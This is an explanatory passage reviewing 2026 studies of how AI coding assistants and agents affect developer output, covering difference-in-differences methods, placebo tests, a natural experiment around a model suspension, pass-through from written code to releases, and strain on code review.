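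In most companies, developers adopt AI in different months. Researchers can line up each developer's record on their own month of adoption, which is called a staggered design. The company with the doubling target is a good example. He and colleagues had records of its pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026 and logs of who used Cursor or Claude Code. Their analysis covers 451 developers who adopted one of the tools and 113 who never did. The main formula is:

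log y*ᵢₜ* = α*ᵢ* + γ*ₜ* + β·Adopted*ᵢₜ* + ε*ᵢₜ*

- y*ᵢₜ* is the number of pull requests that developer *i* opened in month *t*.
- α*ᵢ* is the developer's usual level, so a highly productive person is compared only with themselves.
- γ*ₜ* is what month *t* did to everybody, such as a holiday or a reorganization.
- Adopted*ᵢₜ* is 1 in months when the developer used an AI tool and 0 otherwise.
- β is the effect of adoption, and ε*ᵢₜ* is everything else.

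This formula can underestimate the benefit when it grows over time. Suppose the tool raises a developer's monthly merged pull requests by two in the first month and by another two each month after that. Anna adopts it in January and Ben in March, and each merged ten a month before adopting. Between February and March, Ben goes from 10 to 12 and Anna from 14 to 16. If the calculation uses Anna as a comparison for Ben, the tool seems to have had no effect on him, because both gained two. Newer methods avoid this by comparing adopters only with people who haven't adopted yet.

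The choice of method made a large difference at this company:

| Method | β | Extra pull requests after adoption |
|---|---|---|
| One adjustment for the whole period after the announcement | 0.354 | 42% |
| A separate adjustment for each month (the formula above) | 0.201 | 22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, with only developers who haven't yet adopted as the comparison | 0.162 | 18%, not clearly different from zero |
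| Borusyak and colleagues' method, which predicts each adopter's output without AI | 0.132 | 14%, borderline |

The first estimate is too high because output kept rising throughout the period, and a single adjustment can't account for that. The last two methods avoid comparisons like the one between Anna and Ben, but by early 2026 almost everybody had adopted AI, so they relied on a small group of holdouts, whose output was rising too.

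He and colleagues think the newer methods understate the gain because they attribute the rise in early 2026 to calendar time. Whether this is true depends on why the holdouts improved. Difference-in-differences subtracts any benefit that reaches both groups, even if AI caused it, so the true gain is larger than the estimates if the holdouts benefited from AI indirectly. They may have, because the company started using AI to review code around the time of the announcement, and after that 82% of pull requests got an automated review, whether or not the author used AI. If the holdouts improved for some other reason, subtracting their improvement is correct.

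The researchers' main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times, which is larger than any in the table because it includes a further gain as developers accumulate AI-written code. This further gain is less secure because developers who ship more code also accumulate more AI-written code, so high output could cause heavy use rather than result from it. Heavy users gained about three times, but their output had swung so much before adoption that they failed the check on earlier months. The average and light users passed it.

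### Placebo tests

A placebo test applies the same method where there should be no effect. If it finds one anyway, the method is picking up something else.

He et al. used a placebo test to check whether new models had helped. After Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, AI users' lead over non-users seemed to grow by 0.16 on the logarithmic scale (p = 0.06). The researchers then repeated the calculation as if a model had been released in August 2025, when none had, and got 0.09. Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and the second suggests that AI users' lead could grow by about that much without a new model.

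Murphy-Hill and colleagues used their Microsoft data to estimate how much engineers who had used Claude Code or Copilot CLI in the week of January 5–11, 2026 would have merged without the agents. They fitted a statistical model to 461 earlier days, relating the adopters' output to that of ten groups of non-users, and then used the non-users' output over the next 115 days to predict the adopters'. The adopters merged 24% more than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. In another placebo test, which used a false rollout date of October 6, 2025, the estimated gain was −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to 8.6%.

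The placebo result is good evidence that the model predicts well, but it doesn't exclude activity bias. The adopters were in the study because they used an agent in one particular week of January, not because of anything they did in October. If a burst of work led them to try the agents, it would bias the estimate for the real date but not the one for the placebo date. A more demanding placebo test would take engineers who began using some unrelated tool in a given week and check whether their output rose as well.

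The gain was still 20% in March and April, so a short burst is an unlikely explanation, though a long project could explain it. The engineers could already use Copilot in their code editors, so the 24% is a gain over older AI tools. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, the maker of Copilot CLI.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Activity bias arises because people choose when to adopt a tool. Sometimes an outside event determines when they have access, which economists call a natural experiment. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive cut off access for every customer until July 1. Hua used this suspension to test whether a stronger model helps developers get more work done.

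Claude Code can add a line to a pull request naming the model that helped write it. Hua searched public GitHub projects for these lines and found 297 developers who had named Fable 5 during its first three days. Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who had named Opus 4.8, the strongest model left during the suspension, but never Fable 5. Hua left out the days just after each change, when pull requests might contain older code.

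| Phase (2026) | Pull requests by the 297 developers that named Fable 5 |
|---|---|
| Before release, May 26 to June 9 | none |
| First access, June 9 to 12 | 82.3% |
| Suspension, June 15 to 30 | 0.9% |
| Access restored, July 2 to 15 | 26.9% |

The outcome was the share of pull requests merged within seven days. Hua used difference-in-differences to compare each phase with the suspension, adjusting for developer and day, and averaged the estimates for the two phases with access. The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with access, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to +4.3.

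The design is strong because a rival explanation would have to affect only Fable 5 users, begin around June 12 and end around July 1. Simpler comparisons are less reliable. On seven Wednesdays in July and August, the merge rate for pull requests naming Opus 4.8 was 2.6 percentage points higher than for those naming Fable 5. Within the same developer and project, the gap shrank to 0.9 points and could easily have been chance. Most of the original gap came from differences in which developers used each model and on which projects.

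As a placebo test, Hua compared the two phases in which nobody had Fable 5, before its release and during the suspension. The difference was −2.6 points (interval −6.2 to +1.1), which is consistent with no difference but larger than the effect Hua was trying to measure. The design could have detected a big change in the merge rate, but not a change of a point or two.

The merge rate had little room to rise because of a ceiling effect. Even during the suspension, the 297 developers got 91.8% of their pull requests merged. If Fable 5 had got half of the remaining 8.2% merged, the rate would have risen by 4.1 points, which is still inside Hua's interval. So the data are compatible both with no benefit and with a model that halved the number of unmerged pull requests.

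The developers also merged nearly all of their pull requests themselves, so a better model would raise the merge rate only if they had been rejecting their own work. Hua looked at the share merged within an hour too, which was about 75% and so had more room to rise. It didn't change, but the interval ran from −5.8 to +5.8 points.

The developers also had little chance to benefit. Their first access lasted only three days, hardly enough to learn what a new model is good for. When access returned, they used Fable 5 for about a quarter of their pull requests. Subscribers could use no more than half of their weekly allowance on it until July 7, and Anthropic had just released another model, Sonnet 5. Adjusting for this partial use, Hua estimates a gain of 2.7 points for each pull request that used Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. A gain at the upper end would eliminate almost every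 failure.

The records are also sparse. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name a model in their description, and just 84 of the 253 active Fable 5 users opened any pull request crediting Claude during the suspension. When Hua repeated the analysis on all of the developers' pull requests, the difference was 0.5 points (interval −2.3 to +3.3). But few of those pull requests named Fable 5 even when it was available, which would pull the estimate towards zero.

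The number of pull requests has no ceiling, but Hua couldn't use it for the suspension because the trends weren't parallel. The Fable 5 users opened 4.8 pull requests a day before the release and 5.0 during the suspension. A sample of the comparison group went from 6.5 to 4.1, a drop Hua attributes to how the study picked these people. Difference-in-differences would give the Fable 5 users a gain of 2.6 pull requests a day, even though they didn't have Fable 5 in either phase.

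Hua counted pull requests around six ordinary model upgrades, comparing developers who switched to the new model with those who didn't. In the week after release, those who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests, with an interval from 4.9% fewer to 10.2% more. Hua found no increase in the merge rate after upgrades. Developers chose whether to switch, so this isn't a natural experiment, and one week is very short.

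The title *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* is stronger than the paper's evidence. Hua's study found no sign that better models led to more merged pull requests, but it didn't measure how long the work took. It therefore doesn't contradict METR's pilot, in which people with Fable 5 reached the same result much sooner than people with the older Opus 4.6. The study also can't measure the gain from using AI instead of no AI, because everyone in it could use a strong model throughout.

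### Checks to look for

Some of these problems can't be fixed with records alone, but a careful study will report enough for a reader to spot them. These are the most useful things to look for:

1. How the researchers know who used AI. Usage logs are better than guesses, but even they miss things. At the company with the doubling target, 36 of the 113 supposed non-adopters had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. Counting them as adopters, and moving 87 other developers' adoption dates earlier, raised the first estimate in the table from 42% to 51%.
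2. How many people are left in the comparison group at the end. After the last model release in that study, only 36 developers were working without AI.
3. Output in the months before adoption, shown separately for the group with the largest gain.
4. What made people adopt when they did. A date set by an employer or a government is much better than one the developers chose, and a study of volunteers should adjust for hours worked.
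5. A placebo test that could actually fail for the suspected reason.
6. Results from several methods, including the ones that give smaller gains.
7. The starting level of the outcome. If 92% of pull requests are merged already, "no significant increase" means very little.
8. Whether the comparison is with no AI, with an older model or with less use of the same tool.

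## From written code to released software

Most of the studies so far measure work only up to the merged pull request or earlier, but customers benefit only when the change is released. In the postcode example, the developer spent 20 minutes editing code, and the fix went live about six days after the work began. Pass-through is the share of a gain in writing code that shows up in finished software. Two large studies from 2026 put it well below 100%.

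### How much of the job is coding

One reason faster coding leads to only a small increase in released software is that developers spend most of their week on other work. If coding takes 14% of a developer's time, a tool that halves coding time saves 7% of the week, and one that eliminates it saves 14%. If the developer uses the saved time to do proportionally more of every task, output rises by 7.5% in the first case (1 ÷ 0.93) and 16% in the second (1 ÷ 0.86).

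The source of the often-repeated 14% figure for time spent coding is hard to trace. In its interview about AI gains, DX credits the figure to a study by Brian Houck, a productivity researcher at Microsoft. Houck repeats it in the same conversation, but nobody defines "coding". The closest published figures come from *Time Warp* (2025), a survey that asked developers how many hours they spent on each of many activities. Coding took about 11% of the week, debugging 9%, and pull requests and code review 5%. Microsoft gives roughly 15% for writing new code and 25–30% when testing and debugging are included.

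The definition changes the arithmetic a great deal:

| What counts as coding | Share of time | Extra output if AI halves it | Extra output if AI abolishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing new code | 14% | 8% | 16% |
| Also testing and debugging | 28% | 16% | 39% |

The narrow definition suits autocomplete, which mostly speeds up typing. Agents also run tests and track down bugs, so the second row suits them better.

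The median company in DX's data merged 7.76% more pull requests, close to the increase expected from halving work that takes up 14% of developers' time. The match is probably a coincidence, given the weaknesses of DX's before-and-after comparison.

Developers can also spend the saved time on work other than coding. Houck says that developers now produce about 40% more pull requests per hour of coding but only 5–15% more in total. If the total increase is 10%, coding hours have fallen by about a fifth (1.10 ÷ 1.40 = 0.79). For someone who codes for 14% of a 40-hour week, that frees a little over an hour a week. Noda suspects that developers spread the hour over all their activities and spend some of it supervising agents, but says that DX doesn't yet know.

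Output can rise by more than the 16% in the first row. At the company with the doubling target, pull requests per developer rose 2.09-fold, far more than eliminating 14% of the work and leaving the rest unchanged could achieve. Some of the remaining work doesn't grow with output. A weekly meeting, for example, takes an hour whether the team merges ten pull requests or twenty. Developers can also move hours into coding when each hour of it produces more, as in the 40-hour example, and agents can take over parts of the job outside the 14%. The arithmetic is a fair first estimate for a company that speeds up editing and changes nothing else.

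### Matching each adopter with someone from last year

Demirer and colleagues measured the gain from AI tools at each stage between writing code and releasing software, using public GitHub records for more than 100,000 developers and confidential Microsoft data on who used Copilot. They had to determine when each developer adopted a tool. For autocomplete, they used the start of a Copilot subscription in 2022, when Copilot offered only autocomplete. For Claude Code, they used the first time a developer added the instruction file that the tool reads. Adoption of autonomous agents was easier to date because their pull requests carry a recognizable author or branch name.

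The comparison then works like this:

1. Take a developer who adopted a tool on some date in 2025.
2. Find another developer who opened a pull request on the matching date in 2024 and had made about as many commits in the 12 weeks before it. The pool holds over two million people.
3. Divide each person's weekly output by their own average from before the date.
4. Subtract the match's change from the adopter's change. The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption.

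The researchers went back a year because many apparent non-adopters in 2025 were probably using AI in ways that leave no public trace. People who still avoided AI in 2025 may also have been losing interest in coding, which would have made the adopters look better by comparison.

Step 2 guards against activity bias, because both people were busy on the day. The researchers also ran the same calculation for two tools without AI, GitHub Pro (a paid subscription) and Docker (which packages a program so that it runs the same way on any machine). In the first week after adopting Docker, developers' commits rose by 413%, compared with 259% for interactive agents, so activity bias in the first week is evidently very large. By weeks 21 to 30, the gain had shrunk to 23% for Docker and 14% for GitHub Pro, which the researchers treat as no lasting effect. The gain for interactive agents was still 109%.

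Demirer and colleagues also describe their 36% gain in commits from autocomplete as consistent with the 26% gain in Cui and colleagues' randomized experiments. This is a weaker check than it appears, because the 26% is for pull requests. Demirer and colleagues' own estimate for pull requests is 11%, which is within the experiments' wide interval but much lower than 26%.

Comparing across years creates a new problem because the effects of other changes between 2024 and 2025 can be mistaken for an effect of the tool. Step 3 cancels out fixed differences between the years, but not changes that sped up during 2025, such as the continued improvement of chatbots. The Docker comparison also compares 2025 with 2024, so its 23% includes some of this drift, plus any effect of Docker itself. Even if the whole 23% were bias, most of the gain from interactive agents would remain.

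The data covers only public projects. In November 2025, the researchers' method identified about a quarter of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent, though it could detect most of the agent work those users did.

### The gain at each stage

Here are the percentage increases in weekly output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption (the last column adds unrounded figures):

| | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum |
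|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228 | 741 | 658 | 1,628 |
| Files changed | 51 | 187 | 52 | 290 |
| Commits | 36 | 109 | 34 | 179 |
| Pull requests opened | 11 | 65 | 72 | 148 |
| Projects contributed to | 14 | 26 | 14 | 53 |
| Releases | 10 | 20 | no estimate | 30 |

The paper finds that AI coding tools raise commits by 40% with the first generation, 140% once the second is added, and 180% with all three. With all three, the increase is only 50% for projects and 30% for releases.

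These totals are rough because they add up effects on different people. The autocomplete figures come from 2022 subscribers and the agent figures from people who adopted agents in 2025, many of whom presumably already had autocomplete. If the gains multiply, autocomplete and interactive agents together raise commits by 184% (1.36 × 2.09), rather than the 145% from adding them. If agents mostly replace autocomplete, the total is lower. The 30% increase in releases includes no separate contribution from autonomous agents, which can't publish releases themselves. Without autonomous agents, commits rise by 145% and releases by 30%, which is still a steep drop from commits to releases.

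Some of the drop may come from measuring a different group of developers. Dividing by past output works only for people who had some, so the release figures cover only the 2,800 of 17,346 Claude Code adopters who had put out a release in the weeks before adopting. People who release software regularly are probably among the more active developers, who gained less from agents at every level the researchers checked (62% more commits in the most active quarter, 217% in the least active). But the drop also appeared when the researchers estimated the effects separately for groups with similar activity, so this can't fully explain it.

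Pass-through is better measured from commits than from lines of code, because AI can write longer code for the same job. About 28% of autocomplete's gain in commits reached releases (10 ÷ 36), as did about 19% of the gain from interactive agents (20 ÷ 109). The release gain was 29% for people who adopted Claude Code and about zero for those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or Codex.

With autocomplete, nearly all of the gain in written code that failed to reach release was lost before a pull request existed. Pull requests rose by 11% and releases by 10%, so slow review can't explain the loss. The developer still had to work out what to build and turn the extra code into something worth submitting. Interactive agents raised pull requests by 65%, but with them a large second drop appeared between the pull request and the release.

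### An elasticity of 0.25

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with human effort, as when developers review commits and assemble them into a pull request. The elasticity of substitution describes how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At zero, the two combine only in fixed proportions, like wheels and frames in a bicycle factory, where extra wheels are useless without extra frames. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

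Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by A, and people put the same effort as before into the next stage. The next stage's output then grows by a factor of

G = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity, and θ is the percentage increase in the next stage's output when the stage below produces 1% more. The estimates are σ = 0.25, which makes ρ = −3, and θ = 0.75. If a developer writes twice as much code, the next stage grows by a factor of (0.75 × 2⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3), or 1.43. The model has five steps from lines of code to releases, and applying the formula at each one gives the last column:

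| Code written | Gain at the next stage | Gain in releases |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more | 7% | 2% |
| Twice as much | 43% | 8% |
| Ten times as much | 59% | 9% |
| Unlimited | 59% | 9% |

Small gains pass through each step fairly well, but large ones hit a limit. After the amount of code has doubled once, human effort is the scarce input, so more code adds little. If the elasticity of substitution between code and human effort were 1, doubling the code would raise the next stage's output by 68%, and there would be no limit.

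In this model, which stage a tool improves can matter more than how much it improves it. Doubling the amount of code raises releases by 8%, while doubling the number of projects ready for release, which are one step from being released, raises them by 43%.

The evidence for the estimate is thin. The researchers chose two constants to fit five numbers, all from autocomplete in 2022, and assumed the constants are the same at every stage. They also treated the 228% rise in lines as a 228% rise in useful code. They argue that autocomplete can't pad the code because the developer approves every suggestion, but developers approve long suggestions too. If useful code grew by less than 228%, less of the gain was lost and the true elasticity is probably higher.

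For interactive agents, the formula predicts only about a third of the actual gains in files, commits and pull requests. The researchers take this as a sign that agents help with those stages directly as well as with writing code. That is reasonable, since agents do help with them, but it means that the 0.25 applies when AI helps only with typing. The researchers call the model highly stylized.

### Resolved issues at 718 companies

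Public GitHub projects include many hobbyists. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, instead studied companies, using data from Jellyfish, which sells software that tracks engineering teams' work. The data covers 718 firms and about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. It combines code records with calendars, staff lists and records from Jira, which companies use to track tasks to completion.

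Chen and Stratton use a staggered difference-in-differences design in which companies are the adopters. They argue that early buyers would have followed the same trend as other companies without the tools, because the timing of a purchase depends heavily on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots take. These delays have little to do with how fast a company is growing. A company expecting a busy year might still speed up the purchase, which would make the tools look better than they are.

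| | Assistants (suggestions and chat) | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Resolved issues and epics | small rise, could be chance | small rise, could be chance |

For assistants, only the rise in commits is statistically significant, but for agents, all three gains are. These gains are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because a company counts as an adopter even if many of its engineers don't use the tool.

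A Jira issue counts as resolved once the work is live, after review and release. An epic is a project or feature made up of many issues. The estimates for agents rule out a rise in output of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton compare this limit with the 30% gain in lines of code, but the 23% gain in pull requests is a fairer comparison because pull requests don't increase when the code is merely longer. On that basis, the data is compatible with anything from none of the gain passing through to released software to about half of it (12 ÷ 23), so "no significant rise" doesn't show that output stayed the same.

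A flat count of issues could hide real growth if each issue had become bigger. To check this, Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would take to resolve each issue. They found no sign that the average predicted time rose, as it would have if companies with agents had started taking on harder issues. This is a good check on the planned size of the work, but it can't detect extras that the records don't mention, such as a help page that a developer adds because the agent can write one in a minute.

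The companies didn't use the gain to shrink their teams either. The estimates for agents rule out a fall in total employment of more than 2.9%, but for engineers alone they rule out only a fall of more than 13.8%. So the companies produced more code with about the same number of people and finished, at most, slightly more work.

### Not enough reviewers

Chen and Stratton trace the loss to code review. After companies adopted agents, reviews took longer, reviewers left more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Jellyfish, summarizing an earlier version of the study that covered 500 companies, said code quality didn't seem to be suffering. Both findings can be true, because reviewers caught the problems in the changes they sent back.

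The company with the doubling target has the most detailed record of how this happens. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of pull requests there grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. If developers there had been spending 5% of their week on pull requests and review, as in *Time Warp*, doubling that work would take another 5% of the week, which is most of the 7% that halving a 14% coding share would save.

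He and colleagues also found that pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Reviewers commented on them slightly more but didn't send them back more often, so the delay looks like extra reading and discussion. Developers could also have given AI the trickier jobs, which adjusting for size wouldn't fully correct for.

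Code review is also falling behind at Meta. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that lines per change by human authors rose by 105.9% in a year and the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, with agents responsible for over 80% of that growth. Multiplying the two gives about three times as much code to review per developer. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, though the paper doesn't give the size of the fall, and some large groups had thousands of changes waiting. These year-on-year comparisons can't show how much of the delay AI caused, but reviewers would have to change how they work to read three times as much code.

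### Letting AI review the code

One response is to have AI review the code too, as the company with the doubling target largely did. The share of its pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by any human fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%, and the share that a human approved without comment stayed at about half.

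He and colleagues did not find the damage they looked for. Reverts (changes that undo an earlier one) fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. After an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same project within two weeks than to open a new feature. These results are encouraging, but the measures are coarse and miss outages, gradual decline in code quality, and anything that takes longer than two weeks to surface. They also don't capture how review spreads knowledge of the code among colleagues.

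Meta's system approves changes more selectively. It first checks who or what wrote a change and whether the change touches restricted code. A model then scores how likely the change is to cause an incident, and a language model checks the code for risks. A change that passes every layer can be merged without human review. Changes from fixed scripts that Meta has approved in advance can also be merged this way, and they skip the scoring and the AI review. By the time of the paper, the system had reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged about 331,000. The reviewed changes caused incidents at a fiftieth of the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them at a third of the rate.

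These ratios are weak evidence of whether AI reviews as well as people do, because the system first selects safe changes. For changes written by people, the default setting admits only the 5% with the lowest predicted risk. In the paper's example, the riskiest tenth of changes, by the model's score, contains 60% of those that cause incidents. The other nine tenths would cause incidents at about a thirteenth of the riskiest group's rate, regardless of who reviewed them. Meta could test the AI reviewer by taking changes that pass every layer and randomly sending half to people.

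Companies can automate code review quickly, and one doubled its pull requests per developer that way. But the researchers had no data on what customers received, so it isn't known how much of the increase reached them.

### Are these just early effects?

Chen and Stratton's data ends in March 2026, and Demirer and colleagues' measurements of the output of people who adopted agents end in December 2025. The gains were still growing when the data ended, and better models have come out since. Among developers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the effect on commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The gain in releases also grew gradually after adoption, as one would expect if software takes months to finish, and epics take longer still. At the company with the doubling target, pull requests per developer didn't double until the tenth month.

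The figures of 30% more releases and at most 12% more resolved issues will therefore probably go out of date soon. But if Demirer and colleagues' model is even roughly right, better code-writing tools alone won't close the gap, since unlimited code raises releases by only 9% when people do all the later stages as before. The gap narrows when AI takes over work nearer the release, as Demirer and colleagues also expect it to do. That was already happening by 2025, when autonomous agents raised pull requests by more than commits, and automated review takes it further. Somebody still has to decide what is worth building, and none of the data here shows AI speeding that up.

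### What releases and issues count

Release counts may miss some of the added output. If a team releases every second Tuesday and AI doubles the improvements in each version, the number of releases doesn't change and a study that counts them records no gain. Many web services deploy changes as soon as they merge and never publish a numbered release. Release counts can also overstate output, because a project that publishes a release automatically after every merge will show more releases whenever its developers split their work into smaller pieces.

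The number of issues a team resolves depends on how it plans. If a manager schedules ten issues for each two-week sprint, the team will tend to resolve about ten, and developers with time to spare may fix small problems that nobody recorded as issues. The count then understates the gain from AI. It can also overstate the gain, because a bug that AI introduced becomes a new issue, and fixing it counts as output. Chen and Stratton's prediction of issue length doesn't address either problem, because both affect which issues exist, not how long each takes.

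Demirer and colleagues also examined whether people use the additional software. Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 a month by April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled from 2023, and new Android apps recovered somewhat after years of decline. But total use of each month's new releases in their first three months, estimated from ratings and downloads, didn't rise in any of these stores. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

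The researchers can't tell whether the extra apps are poor or whether good ones are going unnoticed. Usage is a closer measure of value than a count of releases, but people have only so many hours for apps, so total usage could stay flat even if every app improved. App stores also leave out the software that companies write for their own staff.
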